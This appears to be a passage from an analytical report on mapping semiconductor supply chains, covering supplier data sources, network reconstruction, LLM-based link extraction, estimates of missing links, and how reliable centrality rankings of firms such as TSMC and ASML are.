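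The loss estimates range from $45 billion to $1.6 trillion mostly because they differ in how much adaptation by buyers they assume and how many of the buyers' products they count. Revenue overstates the loss, because a carmaker that stops production doesn't have to buy steel. For the first year or so, the estimates that assume little substitution are more believable for advanced chips. Moody's *Semiconductors in 2026* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market at close to 70 percent and that of Samsung, the next largest, at around 7 percent. If Samsung doubled its output, it would still replace only a tenth of TSMC's, even if every design could move to its factories. The loss estimates are also all too old to reflect how much AI companies now spend on TSMC's chips.

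### Why the past says little about ASML and TSMC

TSMC has had only short interruptions. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, it had more than 70 percent of its machines running again within ten hours. In January 2022, a fire at an ASML factory in Berlin damaged part of the production area for wafer clamps, a component of its EUV machines, but ASML avoided a significant loss of output. Both companies recovered well, but these disruptions were too minor to show much about the effects of losing either company for a year.

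The Dutch government has never let ASML deliver an EUV machine to China, so Chinese chipmakers have never had to replace EUV machines in factories already built around them. Their progress shows how far a country can get with older equipment and a lot of money. It can't be used to estimate what TSMC would lose if ASML stopped servicing the EUV machines TSMC already has.

Chipmakers got through the neon and helium shortages because other suppliers made the same gases. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and no lower-priority industry has any that chipmakers could buy. If ASML stopped deliveries, existing machines would keep running for some months, which observers could easily mistake for evidence that the industry could manage without ASML.

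## What supplier data exist and how missing links are recovered

Every ranking of firms starts from a list of who sells to whom, and nobody has a complete list for the chip industry. Researchers assemble partial lists from company filings, commercial databases, customs and tax records, paid market estimates and government surveys. Each source misses different links.

### Company filings and the databases built on them

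Companies listed in the United States have to report customers that provide at least a tenth of their revenue. This threshold skews which links researchers see, as *Firm-level production networks* (Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues, 2026) points out. A company with 20 equal customers reports none of them. The rule can also miss the buyers of a critical product if its maker mostly sells other things. Ajinomoto mostly sells food, so even if the rule applied to it, no buyer of its insulating film would come near a tenth of its sales.

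Companies can also leave out customers' names. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's filing identified its two largest buyers, which accounted for 23 and 16 percent of its revenue in one quarter, only as "Customer A" and "Customer B". Even their names might not reveal who uses the chips. Nvidia's *Segment Information* separates direct customers, such as distributors and server makers, from the indirect customers that buy through them. One direct customer, which accounted for 22 percent of revenue in fiscal year 2026, could be a company that builds servers for several cloud providers.

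Finding chokepoints requires data on suppliers more than on customers, and Chinese disclosures are better in this respect. *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (Fukada and Mizuno, 2026) reports that listed companies in China typically disclose their five largest suppliers as well as their five largest customers. But a cheap, irreplaceable input is unlikely to come from one of the five largest suppliers, and unlisted companies report nothing. In the standard database of these disclosures, the electricity firm State Grid has the most links, 29, while Huawei, which is unlisted, isn't in the top ten.

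Commercial databases start from such filings. Compustat uses only these, while Bloomberg and FactSet add investor presentations, press releases and company websites. According to *Revealing production networks from firm growth dynamics* (2023), FactSet also records when each link was first reliably reported and when it is known to have ended. Most of these databases don't record how much customers pay their suppliers.

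They also miss most links. *Reconstructing firm-level input-output networks from partial information* (2023) counted an average of only 2.9 links per firm in FactSet's 2014 data, which favour large companies and large deals. In tax records with no minimum transaction size, the average firm has about 40 suppliers. The difference in the kinds of firm covered is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since large companies should have more suppliers than small ones.

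The missing links also change the shape of the network. In complete tax records, the firm with the most customers has about ten times as many links as the firm with the most suppliers. Bacilieri and colleagues don't find this pattern in FactSet, so the database probably understates how many companies depend on the most widely used sellers. They also warn that recording problems reduce FactSet's link count in 2022 and 2023, and readers could mistake this drop for an effect of the chip shortage.

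Bacilieri and colleagues cite a comparison that found Bloomberg more comprehensive than FactSet or Compustat. Even so, Graham and colleagues found only 140 links for their 122 chip companies in Bloomberg's data.

### Customs and tax records

American bills of lading, the documents that accompany cargo, cover private companies as well as listed ones, and FactSet uses them to find supply links. But they cover only trade by sea, and chips are light and valuable enough to send by air. Customs statistics include air freight but identify countries rather than companies. Analysts can sometimes work out the company, as when they linked Intel to HBM sent to Malaysia.

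The most complete records come from value-added tax filings. In many countries, companies have to report to the tax office what they sold to each business customer, which shows both the link and its value. Within a country, these records mainly miss transactions below the reporting threshold. Hungary required companies to report only transactions above about €10,000 until 2018, then lowered the threshold to about €1,000 and effectively abolished it in 2021. The average number of trading partners recorded for each company rose as the threshold fell.

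Reporting thresholds make supplier data hard to compare across countries. Green, Palmou and Tsoref (2025), in *Understanding supply chains in OECD countries from VAT transaction data*, found an average of 42 suppliers per firm in Croatia but 8 in Estonia. They consider Estonia's threshold low enough for the data to cover nearly the whole network. Bacilieri and colleagues put Estonia among the countries with high thresholds, which seems right, because two companies could trade almost €1,000 every month, or nearly €12,000 a year, without having to report it. Much of the difference between the two countries may therefore come from their reporting rules.

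For chips, missing foreign suppliers are still the greater problem. Manufacturers in Croatia bought half of their inputs abroad, and those in Estonia 45 percent, but the tax data often give foreign purchases only as a total.

Most of the countries with the best records don't make advanced chips. Bacilieri and colleagues list tax data for Ecuador, Hungary, Belgium and many others, including China, but none for Taiwan. The United States has no value-added tax to generate such records. Japan's main data come from credit agencies, which ask each company to name up to 24 or 60 partners and don't record transaction amounts. The Dutch data come from payments between customers of the same bank.

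Linking the tax records of two countries is technically simple if both use the same company identifiers. The obstacles are mainly legal, because tax offices must protect confidential data and their mandate may not include sharing it. The Dutch and Canadian statistics offices recently tested a secure way to link records, but with mock data.

### Paid estimates of factory capacity

Market researchers sell estimates of what each fab can make. The OECD built its production database mainly from the estimates of two sources, the industry association SEMI and the research firm TechInsights. The database covers 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 are in production and the rest are planned or under construction. Readers can't check the figure for any particular fab because the OECD publishes only totals by country and technology, to keep the companies that supply the data co-operating.

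The two providers often disagree with each other and with the chipmakers. The OECD compared the processes that Samsung offers for making other companies' logic chips, in nanometres:

| Source | Samsung's logic processes (nm) |
|---|---|
| Samsung's website | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14, 28, 70, 90, 130, 180 |
| SEMI | 3, 8, 9, 11, 28 |
| TechInsights | 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, 65 |

The three lists contain 17 different processes, but only two, 3 and 28 nanometres, appear on all three. Some of the differences may be in naming, and the data have different dates. Still, because the providers disagree about which processes one of the world's largest chipmakers offers, their estimates of how much it produces should be treated with caution.

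SEMI lists only one process per fab, often the most advanced, so a plant that mostly makes older chips can count entirely as advanced capacity. Neither provider consistently records what kinds of chip each process can make. For example, a fab may have the right nanometre figure for a designer of power-management chips, but its process may be for radio chips. The data therefore tend to make fabs look easier to replace than they are.

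Chinese capacity is probably higher than the database shows. The OECD notes that Chinese chipmakers have little reason to advertise new capacity while other countries complain about oversupply, and that data providers have sometimes added Chinese investments only after journalists reported them. The OECD gives no margins of error because many entries are educated guesses. It concludes that commercial data can't answer the main policy questions. It plans to add packaging, equipment and materials, where most of the lesser-known chokepoints are.

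### Why companies keep suppliers secret, and what governments can compel

Companies have good commercial reasons for secrecy. Rivals who learn a supplier's name know where to look for scarce capacity. Order volumes can reveal a product launch months in advance. Customers who know a chip's yield, the share of chips that work, could estimate what each working chip costs to make and demand lower prices. Nvidia reserved packaging and memory before its competitors did, and it would have gained less if they had known at the time.

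Governments can ask companies for data they won't publish. In September 2021, during the car chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers about inventories, delivery times and each product's largest buyers. Answering was voluntary, and TSMC said its response disclosed no customer's data. The department still learned that buyers' median stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five days, which public sources didn't show.

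The US government can also use the Defense Production Act to require companies to complete surveys about their industry. In 2024 the Commerce Department used this power to ask American firms about older types of chips made in China. About half of the firms couldn't tell whether their products contained any, so even a legal order couldn't get that information from them.

The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 gives the European Commission weaker powers. In normal times, the Commission monitors the industry with public data and voluntary answers. It can demand information about companies' production only after the member states have formally declared a semiconductor crisis, but the supply chain should be mapped before then.

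A government has the most power over companies on its own territory, but the suppliers hardest to identify are often small foreign firms several steps upstream, which it can't easily survey.

### Inferring links from totals

Researchers can also estimate missing links from partial or indirect data, and *Reconstructing supply networks* (Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to do so. If some links are known, a model can learn what linked firms have in common, such as size, industry and location, and use this to predict other links. A Hungarian study used mobile phone data to infer links.

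Other methods need no known links at all. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2025), in *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, use only an input-output table and the number of firms of each size in each industry. In simplified form, they set the probability that firm *i* sells to firm *j* at

*p* = *x* ÷ (1 + *x*), where *x* = *z* × *m* × (*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ)^*a*

Here *s* is a firm's size, and *m* is larger for pairs of industries that trade a lot. The constant *z* sets the total number of links, and *a* sets how much size matters. The program draws links at random with these probabilities, then divides each buyer's spending among its suppliers as evenly as the known totals allow. For the United States, it produced a network of 6.46 million firms and 340 million links in about four hours on one workstation.

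Bhattathiripad and Veetil checked the method on Japan, where credit agencies have mapped most of the real network. The invented network had about the right proportion of firms with very many customers. That is a good result from so little information, but a network can match the real one in this way and still link the wrong firms.

Most tables put a Dutch maker of EUV machines and a Dutch maker of milking machines in the same industry. If the two firms were the same size, an international version of the model would therefore give TSMC the same chance of buying from each. Köse and colleagues similarly object that this whole group of methods may recover the general structure but can't reliably show how much one particular firm depends on another.

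The value of each link is harder to infer than its existence. *Industry Aware Firm Level Network Reconstruction* (2026) used Hungarian tax data to study maximum-entropy methods, which assume as little as possible beyond the known totals. When the links also had to add up to an input-output table, the estimated values varied too much. Repeatedly rescaling the values until they fitted the totals worked better. Haramboure and colleagues used a similar method to separate chips from laptops.

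*Reconstructing firm-level input-output networks from partial information* deals with FactSet's gaps by adding an artificial firm that trades with every other firm and represents everything the database leaves out. This makes the accounts balance, but it merges all the missing suppliers into one, so it can't reveal an unknown chokepoint.

Invented networks are more useful for studying what incomplete data miss in general. In Bhattathiripad and Veetil's networks, links worth less than 1 percent of a buyer's spending accounted for 88 to 99 percent of firms' reach to their customers' customers. Although the exact figures depend on how the model divides spending, they suggest that a database of major partners shows a firm's immediate neighbours but loses most routes beyond them.

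### Extracting links from text

The alternative is to collect links that somebody has stated publicly. Suppliers name well-known customers to look credible, local governments announce investments, and trade magazines report contracts. Language models have made it easy to read all these sources.

Fukada and Mizuno searched Google for 130,685 Chinese companies, adding phrases such as "major suppliers" and "key customers". A language model then extracted relationships from the short summaries under the search results. In a trial with 100 companies, using the full pages instead yielded about 20 times as many relationships but required processing 251 times as much text.

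The full search produced 722,115 links, compared with 6,534 in the database of Chinese disclosures. Huawei had the most, with 1,610. It still ranked first, with 260, when Fukada and Mizuno kept only links from the websites of the companies involved, so its position doesn't depend on forums and blogs. But BYD, Tencent and Xiaomi dropped out of the top ten, and state-owned companies such as the oil producer CNPC moved up. Consumer brands can get a lot of coverage without having many suppliers or customers.

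Fukada and Mizuno grade each link by the type of website it came from but don't measure how many of the links are real. They rightly say that a missing link isn't evidence that two companies don't trade. Reading only text also misses much of the evidence about chips because it is in diagrams, tables and scanned technical documents, as *GenAI-Driven Approach to RISC-V Supply Chain Exploration* (2026) points out.

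### Mapping the chip industry from its own websites

Köse and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to do this for semiconductors. They started with Orbis, a database of over 460 million companies, and picked out the industries in which known chip firms appear. That left more than 800,000 companies. They then kept only those whose descriptions contained a word such as "wafer" or "lithography", which reduced the number to 21,245, of which 8,538 had their own websites.

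They then retrieved old copies of these sites from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 2015 to 2025. They dropped sites that appeared too irregularly and kept pages that linked to another chip company's site. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to classify about 200,000 pages by whether one company supplied, owned or worked with the other, with "none" as the label for unclear pages. This cost about $130. Just over 1,300 companies had at least one link.

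To check the model, people read 100 of the pages. In that sample, 88.4 percent of the pages the model flagged did describe a business relationship (its precision), and it flagged 70.4 percent of all the pages that described one (its recall). These figures fit a sample in which 54 pages described a relationship and the model found 38 of them and wrongly flagged 5 others. With so few pages, the true recall could be anywhere from about 57 to 81 percent.

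The 70 percent recall figure covers only relationships that a company had put on a page the researchers kept. Most supply relationships never appear on such a page, so the map contains less than 70 percent of the industry's links.

The map shows Nvidia's betweenness centrality rising steeply from 2022 and TSMC's rising steadily from 2020, while Intel's and Arm's fall. Köse and colleagues plausibly connect this with the growth of generative AI. A technical fault left TSMC out of the web archive. The researchers noticed and added it by hand from the company's press releases and news pages, so its score rests partly on a different kind of source from the other firms' scores. It is also worrying that an automatic search missed such an important chipmaker, because nobody would have noticed if it had missed a little-known maker of chemicals.

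Other trends are also ambiguous. New links between American and Chinese firms fell sharply in 2024 and 2025. Köse and colleagues attribute this to trade restrictions, but companies may also have become less willing to publicize Chinese partners. Centrality fell in most regions during the chip shortage, when one might expect bottlenecks to stand out more. The researchers have no firm explanation, but suggest that companies may have changed how they reported their relationships.

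The links have no weights, so a contract for a few test wafers counts as much as Nvidia's whole business with TSMC. The map can help researchers find suppliers to investigate, but it can't show how much a buyer would lose without them.

### Estimating how many links are missing

Köse and colleagues compared their map with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database, and the comparison makes it possible to estimate how many links neither source contains. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake. For two lists with *n*₁ and *n*₂ links, of which *m* are on both, the estimated total is

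*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

The two sources have 493 companies in common. Among these companies, S&P lists 3,031 supply links and the website map lists 1,692, with 380 on both lists:

3,031 × 1,692 ÷ 380 ≈ 13,500

Together, the sources contain 4,343 different links, about a third of the estimated total of 13,500. S&P alone has about 22 percent of the total and the websites about 13 percent. The estimated total works out to 27 suppliers per company within the group. That is plausible compared with the average of about 40 in complete tax records, since these are mostly large companies and the links built up over many years.

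Chance alone would give a margin of error of about 1,100 links either way. Much more uncertainty comes from the method's main assumption, which is that the two lists are independent, so that a link in S&P is no more likely than any other to appear on a website.

That is almost certainly false. Both sources favour large, well-known companies, so they tend to find the same links. This makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low. One can partly correct for it by making a separate estimate for each group of companies. Köse and colleagues divide the 493 into a densely connected core and a periphery:

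| Links between | S&P | Websites | Both | Estimated total | Share found by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two core firms | 1,498 | 552 | 221 | 3,742 | 49% |
| A core and a peripheral firm | 1,086 | 790 | 119 | 7,210 | 24% |
| Two peripheral firms | 447 | 350 | 40 | 3,911 | 19% |

The total rises to about 14,900. The two sources include about half of the links between core firms but only a fifth of those between peripheral firms, and a specialised supplier of materials is likely to be peripheral.

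The correction can't account for links that neither source could ever find. For example, if two companies sign a confidentiality agreement and keep to it, their link can't appear on either list. The true number of links could therefore be considerably higher than the corrected estimate.

Other errors push the estimate up. If the same company has different names in the two sources, a shared link can look like two separate ones, which makes the overlap too small. False links also raise the estimate. If 12 percent of the website links were wrong and S&P contained none of the wrong ones, removing them would lower the simple estimate from 13,500 to about 11,900. S&P's data also go back to 1996, while the archived websites start in 2015, so some links in S&P had ended before the website search could find them. If companies mostly use their websites to list relationships that financial filings leave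 out, the overlap would be small even if the two lists together were nearly complete.

It is hard to say which errors are larger. "About a third" is a reasonable guess for links among companies that both sources cover, but it is probably too optimistic for the whole industry, because companies missing from one or both sources tend to be smaller and less visible.

### Ranking risks from company reports

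A European project uses what companies say about their own risks, so it doesn't need supplier links. ALLPROS, the EU's semiconductor alliance of companies, governments and the European Commission, keeps a "chance-and-risk matrix", which plots each risk or opportunity by its likely impact in euros and the resources needed to deal with it. Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues built a system that adds entries to the matrix automatically (*A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, 2026).

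The system searches for the annual reports, sustainability reports and investor presentations of five companies: Intel, Infineon, Texas Instruments, the gas supplier Air Liquide and the wafer maker Siltronic. A language model extracts every risk and opportunity and assigns it to one of 180 categories, and the system then merges near-duplicates. This left 76,207 items, each with the score

*S* = category weight × recency × link to past events

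The category weight ranges from 0.8 to 1.4, and the last factor raises the score of items linked to major events such as the 2021 chip shortage. For each company's top 100 risks and top 100 opportunities, a language model then raises or lowers the score by up to half, depending on how relevant the item is to chipmaking and to Europe.

A different language model checked 500 items and judged 76 percent fully valid and 92.6 percent at least partly valid. It found no invented items. The errors came from documents about other companies. The extraction therefore seems fairly reliable, but the ranking is less so. When the language model adjusted Infineon's scores, a risk from concentrated manufacturing moved from 77th place to first.

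An industry expert also ranked ten risks and ten opportunities for each company. The average correlation between the expert's rankings and the system's was 0.55 for risks and 0.72 for opportunities, where 1 means the same order. But the expert chose from the system's top 100 and could see its scores, which probably made agreement more likely. For risks, the correlation ranged from 0.24 for Siltronic to 0.97 for Infineon, where several of the paper's authors work.

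Trade restrictions were among the main risks for all five companies. That may well be right, but it is partly a result of the designers giving geopolitical risks the highest category weight. Salkić and colleagues also haven't measured how many risks the system misses. It processes only English text, so it found relatively little about Air Liquide, which publishes mostly in French. Companies also can't report that they depend on a supplier's supplier if they don't know about it.

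## How far the rankings can be trusted when data are missing

A supplier missing from the data gets no rank, and its absence can change the ranks of other firms. In the seven-firm example used earlier to compare centrality measures, an optics maker (A) supplied the only lithography maker (B). B and two interchangeable makers of etching tools supplied a fab, which supplied two designers. B's betweenness was 3 and each etching firm's was 0. If the data leave out A, no path runs through B, so B also scores 0 and looks no more important than the etching firms, either of which the fab could easily replace.

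Wrong weights distort any measure that uses the value of trade. For example, Graham and colleagues give two figures for ASML's sales to TSMC that differ by a factor of 34.

Merging subsidiaries can create paths that no product follows. Köse and colleagues treat all companies that share a web domain as one firm, so Samsung's phone and memory businesses become a single node. A path could then run from a supplier of phone parts through Samsung to a buyer of its HBM. But keeping subsidiaries separate splits a company's links among several names, which makes the company look less central.

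Links also go out of date. Tax data that Köse and colleagues cite suggest about 55 percent of supply links change from one year to the next. Links between fabs and toolmakers probably last much longer, but a map that pools ten years of web pages will still contain some suppliers that buyers have dropped.

### Experiments that damage a network on purpose

To find out how much such errors matter, researchers take a network they treat as complete, introduce errors, and recalculate the scores. In *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (2006), Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt did this with random networks of different sizes and densities. They deleted links or nodes, or added false ones, testing one kind of error at a time. Accuracy fell smoothly and predictably as errors increased. They concluded that it should be possible to put confidence intervals around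 centrality scores, at least when both the network and the errors are random.

The effects of missing data are less predictable in real networks. In *Structural Effects of Network Sampling Coverage I*, Smith and Moody removed nodes at random from 12 real networks. The bias generally grew as they removed more nodes, but how fast it grew depended on the network.

Shvydun (2025), in *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data*, compared 16 centrality measures on 113 networks. For each network and type of error, Shvydun made 1,000 altered copies, changing between 1 and 30 percent of the links, and compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's rank correlation:

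τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Degree, the number of links a node has, was the most robust measure when links were missing. After Shvydun removed 30 percent of the links, the correlation between the old and new degree rankings still averaged at least 0.78. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.78 means that 89 percent of pairs kept their order. Most versions of betweenness did worst, because removing one link can reroute many shortest paths. Borgatti and colleagues had earlier found that all the measures responded similarly to errors, possibly because the random networks they used had fewer of the bridges that make betweenness fragile.

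This is a problem for the chip studies because Graham and colleagues based their ranking on betweenness, which Köse and colleagues call a particularly good indicator of bottlenecks.

Errors in weights did less harm. When Shvydun changed the weights by up to 30 percent, the average correlation stayed at 0.89 or above for every measure tested, but a 34-fold error is far outside that range.

These results are hard to apply directly to chips. Most of Shvydun's networks have fewer than 100 nodes, and about 44 percent of them record which film characters appear in scenes together. Shvydun also tested error rates only up to 30 percent, whereas the overlap between S&P Capital IQ and company websites suggests that S&P lacks nearly four-fifths of the links between the chip firms it covers.

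Comparing two real sources avoids some of these problems. Köse and colleagues ranked the 493 firms that appear in both S&P and their own website map by number of links. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was only 0.38 for suppliers and 0.40 for customers. Shvydun used a different measure, but by a standard approximation these correlations imply that the two sources put about 63 percent of pairs of firms in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Arm has more customers on the website map than in S&P, and Samsung has fewer.

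The two sources do share 380 links, compared with the 165 that Köse and colleagues would expect by chance given how many links each firm has. Both therefore contain real relationships. But the number of links, which is supposed to be the robust measure, gives very different rankings depending on the source.

### Why secrecy does more harm than random gaps

If one of the six links in the seven-firm example goes missing at random, the lithography maker still scores higher than the etching firms in four cases out of six. But if the missing link is always the one furthest upstream, between the optics maker and the lithography maker, the lithography maker never scores higher than them, even though the amount of missing data is the same.

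For chips, the gaps are more like the second case. Upstream suppliers are often small, foreign or unlisted, and their customers have reasons not to name them. Cleaning the data then makes the problem worse. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* found about 9,700 organisations but kept only the 4,520 that appeared in at least three rows of its dataset. This is a sensible way to remove spelling mistakes and irrelevant names, but it would also remove a materials maker that journalists had mentioned once.

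Some experiments have dropped the assumption that data go missing at random. Smith, Moody and Morgan (2017) found in *Network sampling coverage II* that the bias is worse when the missing nodes are central. Köse and colleagues narrowly avoided leaving out a central node when they noticed that the web archive didn't include TSMC.

By that standard, leaving out small suppliers at the edge of the supply network should do little harm to the rankings. But such experiments mainly test whether scores calculated from the remaining data are still accurate. Someone looking for chokepoints also needs to know whether a missing firm should have ranked near the top.

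*The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures* (2017) provides some evidence in the other direction. It simulated networks in which the missing nodes tended to belong to the same closely connected group, as they might if an English-language search missed a cluster of Japanese chemical companies. Centrality measures were generally more reliable than when the same number of nodes were missing at random, presumably because the rest of the network stayed intact. But betweenness became less reliable in scale-free networks, where a few hubs have a very large share of the links. The chip network also has a few very large hubs, so betweenness is again the main concern.

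### Losses that come out too low or too high

Missing detail affects estimates of lost output as well as rankings. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2024) measures what happens to these estimates when economists know only how much each industry buys from every other.

In the paper's example, two firms in the same industry each make a quarter of its output. One supplies a chain that ends in sector 1, and the other supplies a chain that ends in sector 5. If the first firm fails, sector 1 loses 25 percent of its output and sector 5 loses nothing. If the second fails, sector 5 loses 33 percent and sector 1 loses nothing. An industry table records either failure as the same 25 percent shock, so using it gives the same wrong estimate each time, a loss of 12.5 percent in sector 1 and 16.7 percent in sector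 5.

Diem and colleagues used tax records of 1.1 million supply links among 243,399 Hungarian firms in 2019. They estimated the initial shock of the COVID-19 pandemic from how many employees each firm lost between January and May 2020. They then simulated how the losses would spread, using the same model for the individual firms and for the 86 industries they belong to. The estimated loss of output was 11.5 percent at the firm level and 9.6 percent at the industry level.

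They also created 1,000 artificial shocks that hit different firms but added up to the same total in each industry. Because the industry totals were the same, the industry model estimated a loss of 9.6 percent for every shock. The firm-level model gave losses of 10.5 to 15.3 percent, so the industry estimate was too low by 19 percent on average and by 37 percent at worst.

One likely reason is that an industry average spreads a failure across all customers, so no customer loses all of an essential input. That can't be the full explanation, because the gap remained when Diem and colleagues let firms freely replace one input with another, with losses of 9.5 to 10.8 percent in the firm-level version and 5.5 percent in the industry-level version. A model in which prices adjust also gave lower losses at the industry level. Hungary's GDP fell by 14.2 percent in the second quarter of 2020, but the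 main model measures lost sales rather than GDP, so this doesn't show which version was closer.

The errors for single industries were much larger. Losses in computers, electronics and optical products, the industry that includes chips, were underestimated the most, by 59.5 percent on average, while another industry's were overestimated by 150 percent. Even among the 13 Hungarian electronics makers with more than 35 customers each, two firms typically sent only 14 percent of their sales to the same industries. The exact errors won't be the same in Taiwan or South Korea, but there is no reason to think that makers of HBM and makers of car sensors share more customers there.

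Partial maps of firms tend to err in the opposite direction, overstating risk. Bhattathiripad and Veetil took their artificial network of the American economy and removed every link worth less than 1 percent of the buyer's spending, which roughly imitates a database that lists only major suppliers. Average systemic risk among the riskiest 0.1 percent of firms nearly doubled, from 0.00092 to 0.0017. Networks with too few firms also overstated the risk. They therefore recommend treating any risk figure from a partial network as an upper bound.

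That seems right for the highest scores in a network, but not for every supplier. A 1 percent cutoff could remove all the links of a company that sells a cheap, essential chemical, which would reduce its measured risk to zero. *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* (2024) found that the weakest links are also the hardest to reconstruct. For firms with the same true number of suppliers, the reconstructed numbers varied by about six orders of magnitude. Leaving out links below $10,000 cut this to almost three orders.

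### Bounds on a concentration score

Market shares have gaps too, but it is easy to calculate how much they matter. Suppose we know only that the leading supplier has 60 percent of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is lowest if countless tiny firms share the rest and highest if one rival has all of it:

lowest: 10,000 × 0.60² = 3,600

highest: 10,000 × (0.60² + 0.40²) = 5,200

The score for HBM, 3,913, lies inside this range, so we couldn't tell which of the two markets was more concentrated. Knowing the second-largest supplier's share would narrow the range a lot. If that share is 25 percent, for example, the remaining 15 percent of the market can add at most 225 points, and the range shrinks to between 4,225 and 4,450.

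If the leader has at least half the market, the width of the range is the square of the remaining share. If the leader has less than half, the range is narrower than that, because no rival can be larger than the leader. For example, a leader with 40 percent gives a range of 1,600 to 3,600.

These bounds assume that the leader's share is correct, and uncertainty about that share is often the larger problem. For AI chip packaging, TSMC's share is 72 percent in one estimate and 90 percent in another. The first gives bounds of 5,184 and 5,968, and the second gives 8,100 and 8,200. These ranges don't overlap, so settling which year and which kinds of packaging to count would help much more than finding out more about TSMC's rivals.

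### Five firms under each method

The table compares five firms. Their betweenness ranks come from Graham and colleagues' network of 122 chip companies. The last column is an engineering judgement, because nobody has run a loss model on a complete map of the chip industry.

| Firm | Concentration of its market (HHI) | Country trade data | Betweenness rank | Rank by links in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* | What would stop first without it |
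|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 5,184 to 8,200 for AI packaging | Taiwan leads in logic chips | 1 | Below 15 | Most advanced AI chips, after up to 16 weeks |
| ASML | 10,000 for EUV machines | Netherlands is a leading equipment exporter | 8 | Below 15 | New EUV capacity, then existing machines as parts run out |
| Nvidia | – | Design mostly missing | 7 | 2 | Its own accelerators, but not its rivals' |
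| Synopsys | About 2,030 to 2,680 for design software | Design mostly missing | 4 | Below 15 | New designs, but not production of finished ones |
| Carl Zeiss | – | Germany is a leading exporter | Below 15 | Below 15 | New EUV machines, once ASML runs out of mirrors |

ASML has the highest possible concentration score but ranks only eighth by betweenness. Much of this gap would remain even with perfect data, because the two measures capture different things. The concentration score reflects how many companies make EUV machines, while betweenness reflects how many paths between other firms pass through ASML.

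Missing data also lower ASML's rank. If Graham and colleagues' network included five more ASML suppliers with no other links, ASML would lie on the paths between each of them and all 121 other firms, and on the ten paths among the five. This would add 615 points to ASML's score of 1,201, an increase of about half, even though nothing about EUV machines had changed.

Synopsys ranks above ASML partly because the network seems to leave out the links between Synopsys's customers and other firms. The effect of losing Synopsys alone is also a separate question from the effect of losing American design software as a whole, which would be far worse.

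Nvidia ranks second by number of links largely because the search's starting list included it but not the other four firms. Its seventh place by betweenness looks like an error, because the calculation seems to have ignored the direction of supply.

Zeiss ranks low because the data leave out its suppliers and some of ASML's. Including them would raise its score, but no network measure would show that only Zeiss can supply ASML's mirrors unless someone had recorded that fact.

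### How to report a ranking

A rank of "fourth" is more precise than these data support. A rank interval, the range of positions a firm could plausibly hold, would be better. To calculate one, a researcher estimates how likely each recorded link is to be real and how likely each unrecorded link is to exist. The researcher then draws, say, 1,000 possible networks from those probabilities, ranks the firms in each, and reports the range that contains 90 percent of each firm's ranks.

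Ranking by number of links is simple enough to do roughly by hand. If a database records a fraction *p* of all links and lists *k* for a particular firm, then

estimated true number = *k* ÷ *p*

standard error ≈ √(*k*(1 − *p*)) ÷ *p*

Suppose that Bloomberg records a quarter of each chip company's links. Tokyo Electron has 26 links in Graham and colleagues' data, so it would actually have about 104, give or take 35. Lam Research has 22, so it would have about 88, give or take 32. The chance that Tokyo Electron really has more links than Lam would then be only about three in four. TSMC, with 39 recorded links, would usually stay first. But Tokyo Electron, Lam and the three design-software companies all have between 22 and 26 recorded links, so any of them could plausibly rank anywhere from second to sixth.

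Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume that every firm's links are equally easy to find. ASML has 15 recorded links, which puts it seventh. If Bloomberg records only 15 percent of ASML's links but 25 percent of everyone else's, ASML would have about 100 links, the same as Cadence. Researchers should repeat the exercise assuming lower coverage for upstream firms and show how far the ranks move.

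Using several measures helps only if they are based on different evidence. If betweenness, PageRank and degree are all calculated from the same links, agreement between them is less convincing than agreement between a customs record, a market estimate and a supplier map.

A ranking of single firms should also come with a date and a list of dangerous combinations. Fialkowski and colleagues found 28 pairs of Ecuadorian firms whose joint failure would stop more than 90 percent of the network's output, although no firm in those pairs would stop more than 10 percent alone. When they repeated the search with data from 2010, they found only three of the 2015 pairs whose joint failure strongly amplified the damage. An old list is clearly a poor guide to current dangers, though the search doesn't check every pair and may have missed some.

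Engineers then need to check whether buyers could replace the supplier. For a specific product, they should find out who else makes one that meets the specification, how long it would take to qualify, whether the other maker has spare capacity, and how long stocks would last. It would be best to give them both high-ranked and low-ranked suppliers to check, without the scores. If they see the scores, they may defer to the ranking, and if they check only high-ranked suppliers, they won't find the chokepoints that the ranking missed.

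Researchers should state how confident they are in each part of the published result. For ASML, they could report very high confidence that no one else makes EUV machines, moderate confidence in their estimate of how long fabs could run without ASML's service, and low confidence in its network rank.

### Are the rankings good enough for policy?

One view is that the data are too sparse for the rankings to guide policy. S&P and the website map agree only weakly, and the choice of starting companies largely determines which firms rank highest in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. A government that allocated subsidies by betweenness rank would put Synopsys ahead of ASML and give Zeiss nothing.

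Engineering facts are enough to identify ASML and TSMC as chokepoints, so missing network data don't put their status in doubt. Policymakers knew these facts before anyone calculated a centrality score. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. TSMC's customers design their chips for its processes, and Samsung is far too small to take over its work.

Engineers know much less about suppliers further upstream, however. In 2007 Toyota had to stop its factories in Japan for lack of piston rings, even though it employed many good engineers. In 2025 Honda had to stop a plant for lack of Nexperia's parts, which were simple and had seemed easy to replace with equivalents. Engineers can judge a supplier well once someone asks about it, but it is hard to know which of several thousand suppliers to ask about. Even a poor map of the supply chain can help with that.

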